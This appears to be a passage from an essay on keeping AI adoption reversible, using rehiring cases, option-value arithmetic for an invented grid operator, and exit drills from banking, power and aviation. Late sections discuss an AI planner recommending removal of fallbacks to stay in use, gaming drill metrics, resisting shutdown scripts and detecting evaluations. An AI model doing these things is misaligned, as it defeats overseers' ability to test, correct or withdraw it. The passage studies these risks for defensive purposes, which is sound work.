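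On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the work of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The paper also found a rise in the use of tools for getting around the ban, so some of the recovery may have come from people who were using ChatGPT again. The other Italian programmers had been working without ChatGPT only four months earlier.

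### Which companies brought people back?

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer service assistant in February 2024 and said within a month that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna began recruiting human agents again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted to Bloomberg that the company had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs, according to the Associated Press report *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* (Bussewitz, 2026).

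Klarna kept the assistant, however, and by late 2025 it claimed that the assistant did the work of about 850 agents. Customers could reach a person again, but Klarna relied on AI for more of its customer service than before.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls, which it said had reduced the number of calls reaching staff by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, accepted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the workers choose between staying, moving to another role and leaving. The bank was mostly cancelling planned cuts before the workers had left, which is much easier than rehiring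 them.

Ford's reversal was larger and slower. In a statement reprinted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford said it had added more than 350 experienced specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". The hiring took three years, and the recruits included former Ford employees and people from its suppliers, according to Financial Express' *AI no match for engineers?*. Some early reports wrongly said that Ford had replaced 350 workers with AI and then rehired them.

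Charles Poon, who leads vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, admitted that the company had wrongly believed that giving its design requirements to an AI system would be enough to produce good cars. Ford then had the specialists train younger engineers and correct the AI tools. It still uses hundreds of AI-powered cameras to look for defects. Its chief executive says warranty and recall costs are falling. That fits the view that experience was missing, but Ford had been reorganising its quality work since 2023, so the improvement may have other causes.

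Nobody knows how common such reversals are. Hiring managers in several industries told Robert Half, a staffing firm with a financial interest in hiring, that they had cut jobs because of AI and then hired people to do the same or similar work. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. That third would include companies that regretted the decision but couldn't find anyone to rehire, so we can't tell from it how many got their workers back.

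### Was going back easy, or was it only early?

These companies returned to human workers while it was still fairly easy to find people who could do the work. Commonwealth Bank still had its staff. Klarna could recruit from a large labour market, and a new employee can learn within weeks to handle most customer questions. Ford needed engineers with decades of experience, and it found them because Ford and its suppliers had spent those decades training engineers.

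Early successes in withdrawing AI systems can be misleading. Suppose a company replaces 100 specialists with an AI system and would need 60 of them to restart the work. If a fifth of those still available retire or settle into other careers each year, 64 are left after two years and 51 after three. The company could reverse its decision at any time in the first two years, so a researcher who looked only at that period would see every attempt succeed. After three years, the attempt would fail unless the company could hire specialists trained elsewhere.

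If withdrawing an AI system were easy in general, companies would find it about as easy after ten years of use as after one. Nobody can yet make that comparison, because most organisations have used the current kind of AI for only a few years.

| Withdrawal | Time in use beforehand | Main exit | What people still had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | One to two years | Another supplier, with some work by hand | Rival models and working analysts |
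| GPT-4o, August 2025 | 15 months | A newer model, until OpenAI restored the old one | GPT-5, and a developer that could reverse the removal |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 21 months | A newer model | Six months' experience of the alternatives |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Three days | An older model, though some work stopped | Last week's tools and habits |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Four months | Doing without, or getting around the ban | Recent practice at working alone |
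| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Weeks | Human work | Nearly all the staff |
| Klarna, 2025 | Over a year | Human work, alongside AI | A large supply of workers |
| Ford, about 2023 to 2026 | Not reported | Human work, alongside AI | Engineers trained before the AI tools |

Longer use seems to go with slower exits. People stopped using Fable 5 in an evening, whereas the Pentagon needed seven months to stop using Claude. But the Pentagon would have been slower in any case, because it has to certify what it installs and was fighting a war. GPT-4o is a slightly fairer comparison with Fable 5, since people used both as general assistants and lost both without warning. When users lost GPT-4o after 15 months, their protests led the developer to change its decision. But some of them were attached to the model's personality and might have been just as upset after three months.

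None of these cases concerns a system that people could no longer replace. The Pentagon came closest to running an essential service with AI, but analysts could still read the underlying data themselves. The outages of September 2026 don't provide such a case either, because people knew the systems would return within hours.

Such a case might also go unreported, since an organisation that can't leave renews its contract just as a satisfied one does.

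## When is it worth paying to keep a way back?

It is worth paying to keep a way back if people might learn something that would make them use it, and if it would work when they tried. For much of what people depend on, nothing they might learn would make them go back. Hunting and gathering could feed only a small fraction of the world's more than 8 billion people, cities can't manage for long without electricity, and measles epidemics would return if countries stopped vaccinating. People are far better off with farming, electricity and vaccines than without them, so an evaluator can't reject a plan merely because people would come to depend on it.

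An evaluator also cannot demand that everything be reversible. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that time runs in one direction, so any loss is in a sense irreversible. An evaluator who rejected all irreversible effects would have to reject every plan, including doing nothing.

After some 10,000 years of farming, it's hard to imagine a discovery that would make people want to go back to foraging. They may well discover that a particular pesticide is harmful, but they can usually replace it and go on farming. Vaccination is similar. The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a common stomach infection in infants, in 1998. The manufacturer withdrew it the next year after doctors linked it to a rare bowel obstruction, and the country's other vaccinations continued. Americans depended on vaccination in general but had kept a way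 back from the vaccine they knew least about.

### Is AI different from earlier tools?

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and critics later raised similar worries about printing, calculators and search engines. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) accepts that the feared collapse never came but argues that AI differs from these earlier tools in three ways. AI can replace judgement, not just a narrow skill like the arithmetic a calculator took over. Companies build much of today's AI to hold people's attention, which nobody designed calculators to do. And a personalised AI system learns its user's habits while she gets less practice at deciding for herself.

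These differences apply more to a personal assistant than to a dispatch system, which does one job and doesn't need anyone's attention. The supplier of a dispatch system wants the operator to renew its contract, but so does a company that services generators. A more important difference between the grid operator and a farmer is how much each still has to learn. The operator has a few years' experience with the system and can't judge the system's plans for itself.

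### The value of deciding later

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed how to put a value on the chance to learn before deciding.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the idea with a piece of land that people can either preserve or develop, now or later. Development is permanent. Suppose they preserve the land for now, and let P and D be the later benefits of preserving and developing it. If they learn P and D before making the later decision, they can pick whichever is larger. If they have to settle everything today, they can only pick the one with the larger average. The option value is the difference:

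option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The value is never negative, because people who learn more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so the formula applies even to an operator that cares only about average results.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses a forest as an example. Preserving it permanently brings total benefits of 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for now and clearing it later brings 140 in either case. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. People who had to decide today would preserve the forest permanently, for an average of 190. People who could wait would keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, for an average of 230, so the chance to decide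 later is worth 40. If a poor forest were worth 150 instead of 60, they would preserve it whatever they learned, and the chance to decide later would be worth nothing.

There is little evidence on how large option values are in practice. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. It also cites a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which respondents valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up.

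The result is also less general than the simple formula suggests. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that uncertainty favours keeping options open in more cases than economists had recognised, but may not when people strongly prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time.

The grid differs from the forest in two ways. First, a grid operator learns about a dispatch system mainly by running it, whereas Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whatever people decide, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value*. The operator may learn very little by waiting, so it has a better case for adopting the system and keeping its dispatchers than for postponing the decision. Second, a preserved forest is still there when people want it, while an operator has to maintain its fallback.

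### What is a fallback worth to the grid operator?

Suppose that the operator will use the AI system for five years and that there is a 10% chance that it proves harmful in that time. The harm would cost $200 million if the operator couldn't withdraw the system and $20 million if it could. A fallback costs $2 million a year. To keep the sums simple, ignore discounting and assume that the operator would notice the harm. The value of the fallback is then

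chance of harm × chance that the fallback works × loss avoided

where the loss avoided is $180 million. In millions of dollars over the five years:

| Fallback | Chance that it works | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly reliable | 100% | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Never rehearsed | 40% | 7.2 | 10 | −2.8 |
| Rehearsed in drills costing 0.5 a year | 90% | 16.2 | 12.5 | 3.7 |

The 18 in the first row is the option value, in Arrow and Fisher's sense, of being able to withdraw the system. An operator that had to keep the system whatever it learned would lose $20 million on average. One that could withdraw a harmful system would lose $20 million in one case out of ten, or $2 million on average, which is $18 million less.

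In this example, an operator that never rehearses would do better to close its fallback. Drills cost $2.5 million and add $9 million to the fallback's value, so managers who cut them to save money would be left with a fallback that costs more than it is worth. The 40% and 90% figures are invented, and an operator would need evidence from its own drills to replace them.

The operator also has to notice the harm and act on it. If it did so only half the time, the rehearsed fallback would be worth $8.1 million, less than its cost. Managers may hesitate, like the firm in Dixit's example. Paying for dispatchers and drills therefore makes little sense unless somebody is watching for harm and has the authority to act.

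A fallback can also be a reason to adopt a system. *Pessimism, disinvestment and NPV* argues that the option to close a project later can account for much of the project's value, and can justify projects that looked too risky. Suppose the AI system would bring benefits of $18 million over the five years, before counting any harm. With an expected loss of $20 million, the operator should turn it down. A rehearsed fallback reduces the expected loss to $3.8 million and costs $12.5 million, including drills. The total is then $16.3 million, which is less than the benefits, so the system is worth adopting.

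### How likely does harm have to be?

Whether a fallback is worth paying for changes quickly with the chance of harm. The next table gives the net gain from each fallback, again in millions of dollars, assuming the operator would otherwise keep the system.

| Chance of harm in five years | Perfectly reliable | Never rehearsed | Rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −6.4 | −8.6 | −9.3 |
| 5% | −1.0 | −6.4 | −4.4 |
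| 10% | 8.0 | −2.8 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 26.0 | 4.4 | 19.9 |

The rehearsed fallback breaks even when the chance of harm is about 7.7%, and the unrehearsed one when it is about 13.9%. An evaluator therefore only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 7.7%. That may still be hard for a new kind of system, and a planner's assurance that the figure is 2% shouldn't settle it.

The size of the harm matters just as much. If a winter blackout could cost $2 billion instead of $200 million, and withdrawal would still limit the loss to $20 million, the rehearsed fallback would break even at a 0.7% chance of harm.

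The chance of harm may fall as the operator gains experience. If the system works well for many years, the operator might reasonably decide that it no longer needs manual dispatch. But ten mild winters are weak evidence of how the system will perform in a severe one. And if the supplier replaces the underlying model every year, much of the operator's experience will be with models it no longer uses.

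### Is an option lost if nobody wants it any more?

The example has assumed that people would want to return to manual dispatch if the AI system proved harmful, but they may stop wanting to because the option has gone. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) discusses a hungry fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls a preference that has adjusted to what is available an *adaptive preference*. If all that matters is satisfying wants, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps it away from the grapes. But Elster points out that the fox thinks they are sour only because it expects to be kept away from them, so its opinion can't justify keeping it away.

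Elster has two objections to judging a policy by whether it satisfies adapted wants. First, if people's wants always adjusted to what they had, every policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not help anyone choose between policies. Second, the fox who calls the grapes sour would still have been better off with them. The first objection is more serious for an evaluator, because a planner that removed people's options and left them content would pass any test based on how they felt afterwards.

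Elster doesn't object to every change of this kind. A Buddhist who sets out to want less is shaping her own character, while the fox's desires change through a process that works "behind his back". Managers would be more like the Buddhist if they deliberately gave up manual dispatch after comparing it with the AI system, and more like the fox if they lost interest in it only after the last dispatchers had left.

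Margondai and colleagues describe a similar change in people who use AI, which they call *preference inversion*. A person shows it only if she prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it to the required standard without help, and discounts or denies what she has lost. Someone who prefers help but could still do the work, or who knows what she has given up, is delegating rationally.

The third condition separates two operators that would otherwise look the same in year six. Both prefer the AI system, and neither could manage without it. One tells its regulator that it would need at least a year before it could run the grid by hand, and considers the risk acceptable. The other denies the loss, wrongly claiming that it could take over next month. The regulator could tell them apart by asking each operator how long a return would take and comparing the answer with the results of a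 drill.

The condition would be harder to apply to someone who understands the loss and doesn't care about it, because "discounts" could mean that she underestimates the loss or that she has weighed it and found it small. Preference inversion is a theoretical prediction that Margondai and colleagues haven't tested.

### Should later preferences count fully?

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if adaptive preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. He has a point, since people often adapt to their circumstances without harm. For example, a child who grows up far from the sea may never want to sail, and that preference doesn't need correcting.

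A stronger form of this view is that later preferences count as much as earlier ones. People in 2050 will have to live with their electricity system, and it isn't obvious why their grandparents' attachment to manual control should bind them. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a pill that replaces a man's desires with new ones that he will satisfy better. If only his lifetime well-being matters, he should take it, even though he would stop caring about everything he cares about now. Many people would refuse, which suggests they don't judge a life only by how well it satisfies whatever desires the person ends up with.

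But people often make choices that will change what they value. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes that someone facing such a choice, such as whether to have a child or move to another country, treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that an adaptive preference can be good for the person who now has it, even if her earlier self would have done better to change in some other way. If so, someone who has grown used to the AI system could be right to want to keep it, even if the people who adopted it were wrong to let the alternative disappear.

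For the grid, we can mostly avoid choosing between these views, because the value of manual dispatch depends on what people would want if they learned the AI system was unsafe.

The philosophical disagreement matters more when nobody would want the option back, whatever they learned. The economists' formula then gives the option a value of zero. In *The instability of freedom as noninterference*, Philip Pettit describes Isaiah Berlin's view that freedom requires every option to be accessible, including those a person doesn't want. On that view, people have still lost some freedom, but an evaluator can't use it to work out how much to spend on preventing the loss. Pettit thinks freedom also requires that nobody has the power to take an option away. A supplier that could switch off the operator's manual consoles would have that power even if it never used it.

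Krook (2025) goes furthest, arguing in *When Autonomy Breaks* that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy, even if the AI system acts in people's best interests. He recalls that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by claiming that enslaved people were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This is a good reason to distrust reports of contentment from anyone who profits from the arrangement. But if Krook's claim held for every loss of autonomy, no fallback would be too expensive. He is mainly concerned with AI systems that decide how people vote, work and love, and his argument is much more plausible for those than for AI systems in a control room.

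### Who pays, and who benefits?

The fallback's net gain of $3.7 million includes the losses avoided for everyone, but the operator may bear only some of those losses. Suppose a quarter of the avoided loss would fall on the operator and the rest on its customers. The rehearsed fallback would then be worth about $4 million to the operator but cost it $12.5 million. Its managers would refuse to pay, and that would be the right financial decision for the operator. A regulator could require the fallback anyway, or let the operator recover the cost through electricity bills.

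A planner may value the fallback even less. If it were sure that the chance of harm was 1%, it would value the rehearsed fallback at $1.6 million and recommend closing it. That recommendation could be honest, because the planner may have little left to learn about its own plan. The evaluator still has a lot to learn, so the same fallback is worth more to the evaluator. A planner that wanted to stay in use would also recommend closing the fallback, and the evaluator might not be able to tell it from an honest one.

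Later generations can't pay today's dispatchers, and today's customers may not want to pay on their behalf. The value of helping them depends heavily on the discount rate. Avoiding a certain loss of $180 million in 30 years is worth about $99 million today at 2%, but only about $18 million at 8%, a rate a private firm might use. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that when nobody knows what future people will want, keeping an asset for them can have considerable value. Under certain conditions, allowing for this has the same effect as using a lower discount rate. A government might therefore keep manual dispatch where a firm would close it, even if they agreed about every risk. But each new generation would also have to pay for training and drills, and might reasonably prefer to spend the money on something else.

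## How can an evaluator test whether a plan can really be undone?

The most direct test is to withdraw the AI system temporarily and see whether the people who would have to replace it can do the work. Banks, grid operators and airlines use partial versions of this, and have often found that fallbacks which looked sound in a plan lacked something when people tried to use them.

### A test in six steps

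An evaluator should start before the operator adopts the plan, while refusing it is still cheap.

1. Name the people who would reverse the plan, including who would decide and who would then do the work.
2. List everything they would need, such as staff, equipment, data and the cooperation of customers.
3. Set limits on time and cost. The time limit should depend on how fast the harm would grow.
4. Forecast each item on the list for years 1, 5 and 10, assuming that the plan goes ahead as proposed.
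5. Withdraw the system in an exit drill and compare the results with the forecast.
6. Approve the next stage of the plan only if the drill succeeds.

A reachability score can include help from the AI system itself, whereas this test counts only what the named people could do.

### What would the test show about the grid?

In the invented grid, the head of operations would decide to withdraw the AI system, and five shifts of eight dispatchers would take over. They could not issue the thousands of instructions an hour that the batteries and rooftop solar panels will eventually need. The operator therefore plans for a simplified grid, in which those devices follow fixed schedules set the day before. The supply would be less steady, but customers would still have power.

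The evaluator sets two time limits. A planned withdrawal can take the 30 days in the contract. If the AI system is making dangerous mistakes, dispatchers have to take over within two hours, because the grid's reserves would last about that long. The cost limit is $15 million, the most the operator could pay without borrowing.

| What the operator would need | Limit | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
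| Dispatchers who could pass a manual test | At least 40 | 44 | 3 | 0 |
| Working manual consoles | At least 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Instructions an hour on the simplified grid | At most 240 | 160 | 210 | 290 |
| Hours to an emergency takeover | At most 2 | 1 | No full shift | No full shift |
| Days to a planned withdrawal | At most 30 | 7 | 380 | 1,100 |
| Cost of withdrawal | At most $15 million | $1 million | $35 million | $90 million |
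| Large customers that have given up backup power | At most 20 | 5 | 55 | 140 |

The plan meets every limit in year one, only one in year five and none in year 10. Keeping the original 40 dispatchers wouldn't fully solve the problem. Each can issue about 30 instructions an hour, so by year 10 even the simplified grid would need 10 people on each shift, or 50 in all. The operator's staff also can't do anything about the factories that have sold their generators. The operator would have to warn factories early that the supply might become less steady, or pay them to keep their generators.

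The evaluator should make these forecasts itself instead of taking them from the planner. It can use the dispatchers' ages and past resignation rates to estimate how many will leave, and ask the manufacturer how long it will supply parts for the consoles. Some figures will still be guesses, as were the early estimates of how long the Pentagon would need to replace Claude.

### Running the drill and acting on the result

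Suppose the plan has four stages. The AI system first advises the dispatchers, then runs one district, then runs the whole grid. In the last stage, the operator cuts its staff and scraps the old consoles.

Before the third stage, in year two, the evaluator picks dispatchers at random to run the district by hand for four weeks in January. The AI system keeps running where they can't see it and steps in if the supply becomes unstable, but the evaluator counts every intervention as a failure.

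In the first week each dispatcher manages 20 instructions an hour instead of 30, rising to 26 by the fourth week. A full shift of eight would therefore manage 160 an hour at first and 208 by the fourth week, when the whole simplified grid needs about 170. The operator could probably cope with a planned withdrawal, which leaves time to practise, but not with an emergency. The evaluator holds back the third stage until the dispatchers have worked regular manual shifts and passed a second drill.

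The fourth stage needs the strictest test because its staff cuts cause most of the bad figures for year five. If the evaluator approved the cuts and a drill failed a year later, the operator would have to rebuild the staff it had cut.

### Can banks leave their technology suppliers?

Article 28 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA; European Union, 2022) requires financial firms to be able to end a technology contract without disrupting their business or harming service to clients. Firms must identify alternatives and plan how to move their services and data, and their exit plans must be "sufficiently tested". These duties have applied since January 2025 to services that support critical or important functions. An AI system that a bank rents could be one of those services.

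A European Union technical standard (2024) requires firms to test their continuity plans against "severe but plausible scenarios", including failures of services from outside suppliers. But a firm could pass such a test by getting through a temporary disruption, without showing that it could leave its supplier permanently.

British rules distinguish between a planned exit and a *stressed exit*, in which a firm has to leave a supplier that has failed or become insolvent. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, sets out its expectations for both in *Outsourcing and third party risk management*. According to *Banking on resilience*, a summary by the trade association techUK, firms must test their stressed exit plans and present the results to the regulator.

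There is little public evidence on how well these exit plans work, because firms mostly share them only with supervisors, but an earlier case suggests what can go wrong. In April 2018, after more than two years of preparation, the British bank TSB left the computer systems it rented from Lloyds, its former owner. The customer data moved successfully, but the new platform failed and up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts. TSB didn't return to normal until December. A review by the law firm Slaughter and May found that performance tests had covered only one of the two data centres the new platform would rely on.

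### What happened when regulators rejected banks' own plans?

Large American banks must write *resolution plans*, or living wills, which describe how they could go through bankruptcy without spreading the damage. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) received the first plans in July 2012 and found significant gaps. In 2013 they named five obstacles that the banks had to address, including cooperation with foreign authorities and access to enough cash.

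In April 2016, four years after the first submissions, the Federal Reserve (2016) and the FDIC rejected the plans of five banks, including JP Morgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, finding that they were not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. The regulators disagreed about two other banks, with only the FDIC faulting Goldman Sachs's plan and only the Federal Reserve faulting Morgan Stanley's. Expert regulators can disagree about whether a written plan would work, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on reading one.

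The rejections led the five banks to improve their plans. They had until 1 October to fix the problems or face stricter capital rules or limits on their growth, and four fixed them in time. The regulators restricted the expansion of the fifth, Wells Fargo, in December and lifted the restrictions the following April, after it had submitted a better plan. None of these banks has since failed, so nobody knows whether the improved plans would work.

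Even a workable plan may go unused. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready, but they feared that using it would set off a wider financial crisis and arranged a takeover by UBS instead. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later concluded that resolution had been a workable alternative. An exit drill should therefore test the managers as well as the dispatchers. The evaluator could give the managers realistic evidence that the AI system was causing harm and see whether they ordered its withdrawal.

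### Do power stations restart when the grid goes dark?

Most large power stations need electricity to start, so after a total blackout a grid depends on a few *black-start* units that can start without it. Operators test these units. A 2018 study by FERC, the US energy regulator, and its partners examined wider tests, which check whether a unit can energise the equipment that the restoration plan relies on, as well as start. The study concluded that grid operators had enough black-start units. According to Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources*, the wider tests helped utilities correct their plans and computer models.

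A plan could list enough black-start units, the generators used to restart a grid after a blackout, even if some of them would fail in a severe winter. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, more than 150 of these units in the eastern United States had outages. The grid as a whole stayed up, so they weren't needed, but a blackout that week could have lasted much longer than the plans assumed.

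NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, covered what the tests had missed in a follow-up survey, *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025). About half of the gas-fired black-start units in the survey could burn a second fuel, but only a few owners reported test-starting a unit on it. At least one unit had to start on natural gas before it could switch to its backup. Of the 79 respondents, 42% had no firm contract for fuel or its delivery. Most owners hadn't checked whether their backup fuel supplier could deliver during a blackout, and many would have tried to reach it by email or landline.

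Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids after a total blackout on 28 April 2025. Some initial attempts failed, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest, but within three hours Spain had eight separate sections of its grid running. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* also reports communication problems between grid companies and large users. Portugal needed 12 hours to restore its transmission grid, and Spain needed 16. They could bring in power from neighbouring countries and try other units when one failed. An operator whose fallback is a single team with a single set of consoles would not have those alternatives.

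*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, makes recommendations on black-start testing and communication. The trade publication Digital Substation calls for mandatory tests every three years, or after any significant change to a unit's voltage regulation or protection systems. An evaluator could similarly require a new exit drill whenever the supplier replaces the model behind the dispatch system.

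Before the blackout, Spanish operators were switching some voltage equipment by hand, and the final collapse took about 90 seconds, too fast for them to keep up. The grid operator's fallback should therefore keep simple automatic protection and rely on people only for tasks they can finish in time.

### Do airline pilots practise flying by hand?

Regulators have encouraged airline pilots to keep practising manual flying but have been slower to find out whether they do. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert urging airlines to promote manual flying in suitable conditions. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand and lacked an adequate process for assessing their manual skills. In 2022 the FAA published fuller guidance that again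 recommends opportunities for manual flying. An evaluator who only told dispatchers to practise could know just as little about whether they did.

Practice also has to match the emergency. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, where it handles differently. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings and to recover from full stalls.

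Familiar tests can make pilots look better prepared than they are. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator with emergencies such as stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded well and consistently when an emergency occurred as it had in training. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more.

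### Has anyone required such tests for AI?

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) came close to requiring an exit drill for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part. The organisation using the system would have had to be able to disable it and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Every year, it would also have had to review and test a plan for continuing to operate without AI. The bill didn't specify how long a test should last or what would happen if the organisation failed.

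MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement before the bill passed. The final law, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), only requires the organisation to write a reasonable risk management policy. The organisation can write it after it has started using the system, when the operator might already have cut its night shift.

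The final law points organisations to recognised standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This voluntary framework calls for ways to override or deactivate an AI system that isn't working as intended. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including some that electricity suppliers use for safety, to have a stop button or equivalent. Both measures help people stop a system, but neither requires an operator to show that its staff could do the system's work afterwards.

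Much AI research on shutdown studies the system's behaviour. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Palisade Research, 2025) found that some models interfered with a script that would have switched them off before they finished their tasks. A model that always allowed people to switch it off would pass this test, even if nobody could replace it.

### How can a drill mislead?

A short drill, like a short outage, may end before the fallback's reserves run out. The best remedy is to run a longer drill in one district and measure the reserves being used up, such as spare parts or rested staff. No drill can test what would take years to appear, such as whether young engineers would again choose dispatching as a career.

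The operator may also choose its best people for the drill. Suppose that ten of its 40 dispatchers can still run the grid by hand. Eight volunteers could easily all come from those ten, while a random shift of eight would include two of them on average. The evaluator should therefore draw names from the staff list and count anyone who declines as unable to do the work. It should also keep some details secret, because the pilots did much worse when emergencies surprised them. Full surprise would be risky on a live grid, so a reasonable compromise is to announce the week of the drill but not the hour or the fault. According to NERC, the inquiry into Winter Storm Elliott recommended studying whether unannounced tests, which the Texas grid already used, would make black-start units more reliable in extreme cold.

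Another AI system may be doing part of the work without anyone mentioning it. The dispatchers might get their demand forecasts from a second supplier's model, or ask a chatbot what an alarm means. Their fallback would then still depend on AI, much as the backup fuel works only after the unit has started on gas. Before the drill, the evaluator should list the software that staff may use and disconnect the rest. The list can include another supplier's AI only if the evaluator is testing a change of supplier. The evaluator can't be sure of finding every AI system, because software companies don't always disclose which AI models their products use, and some may not know what their own suppliers use.

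A planner that has learned what the evaluator measures is the hardest to guard against. If the evaluator counts consoles, the planner can recommend buying consoles and cutting training. It can also schedule the power plants so that the week of the drill is unusually easy. A system that earns approval by passing drills may learn to do these things without intending to deceive anyone.

Volkswagen did something similar on purpose. In 2015 it admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading AI models could also tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

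The evaluator can choose the date and the fault for each drill, keep some measures secret and change them between drills. It should also look at evidence from outside the drills, such as what happens during real outages, just as researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. These steps make cheating harder, but nobody knows of a reliable remedy if the planner understands the grid and the evaluator better than the evaluator understands the planner.

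### What can a partial test establish?

A drill can't reproduce a permanent withdrawal across a whole society, because the participants know that the AI system will return and the rest of the economy keeps running as usual. These differences are a serious reason not to treat a successful drill as proof, but they weaken the evidence from a failed drill much less. If randomly chosen dispatchers can't run one district for four weeks with outside help, they almost certainly couldn't run the whole grid for good on the same notice. They might with two years' notice, so the evaluator should compare drills only with withdrawals that give similar notice.

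Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability for another reason. If a fallback works with probability p and the drills are independent, its chance of passing n drills in a row is

p^n

A fallback that works only half the time would pass three drills in a row one time in eight. An evaluator would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a fallback works at least 90% of the time, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. At four drills a year, that would take more than seven years, during which the staff, the grid and the AI system would all change. The evaluator can learn faster by testing the parts separately. Forty dispatchers who each work one manual shift a month provide 480 results a year, although these are weak evidence of whether the whole team could cope with a crisis.

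Partial tests can also provide data for forecasts. The hypothetical January drill showed how much speed the dispatchers had lost and how quickly they regained it over four weeks. Without those figures, the evaluator would have had to guess whether 30 days' notice was enough.

An evaluator can find some effects of a society-wide withdrawal without a drill by adding up everyone's plans. Suppose 12 grid operators each plan to hire 15 retired dispatchers in an emergency, and only 60 are willing to return. Each plan looks sound by itself, but together the operators need 180 people. Similarly, some of the American generators meant to restart the grid after a blackout (black-start units) need gas from pipelines whose compressors need electricity. NERC found no analysis to support the common assumption that gas would keep flowing early in a blackout.

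Joint exercises can reveal more of these conflicts. Every two years NERC runs GridEx, in which hundreds of organisations practise responding to a simulated attack on the grid. They don't switch off any real power, so the exercise tests how well people communicate and make decisions more than whether the equipment works. In a similar exercise for AI, grid operators, hospitals and banks could all lose the same model at the same time, to find out how many of their plans rely on the same contractor.
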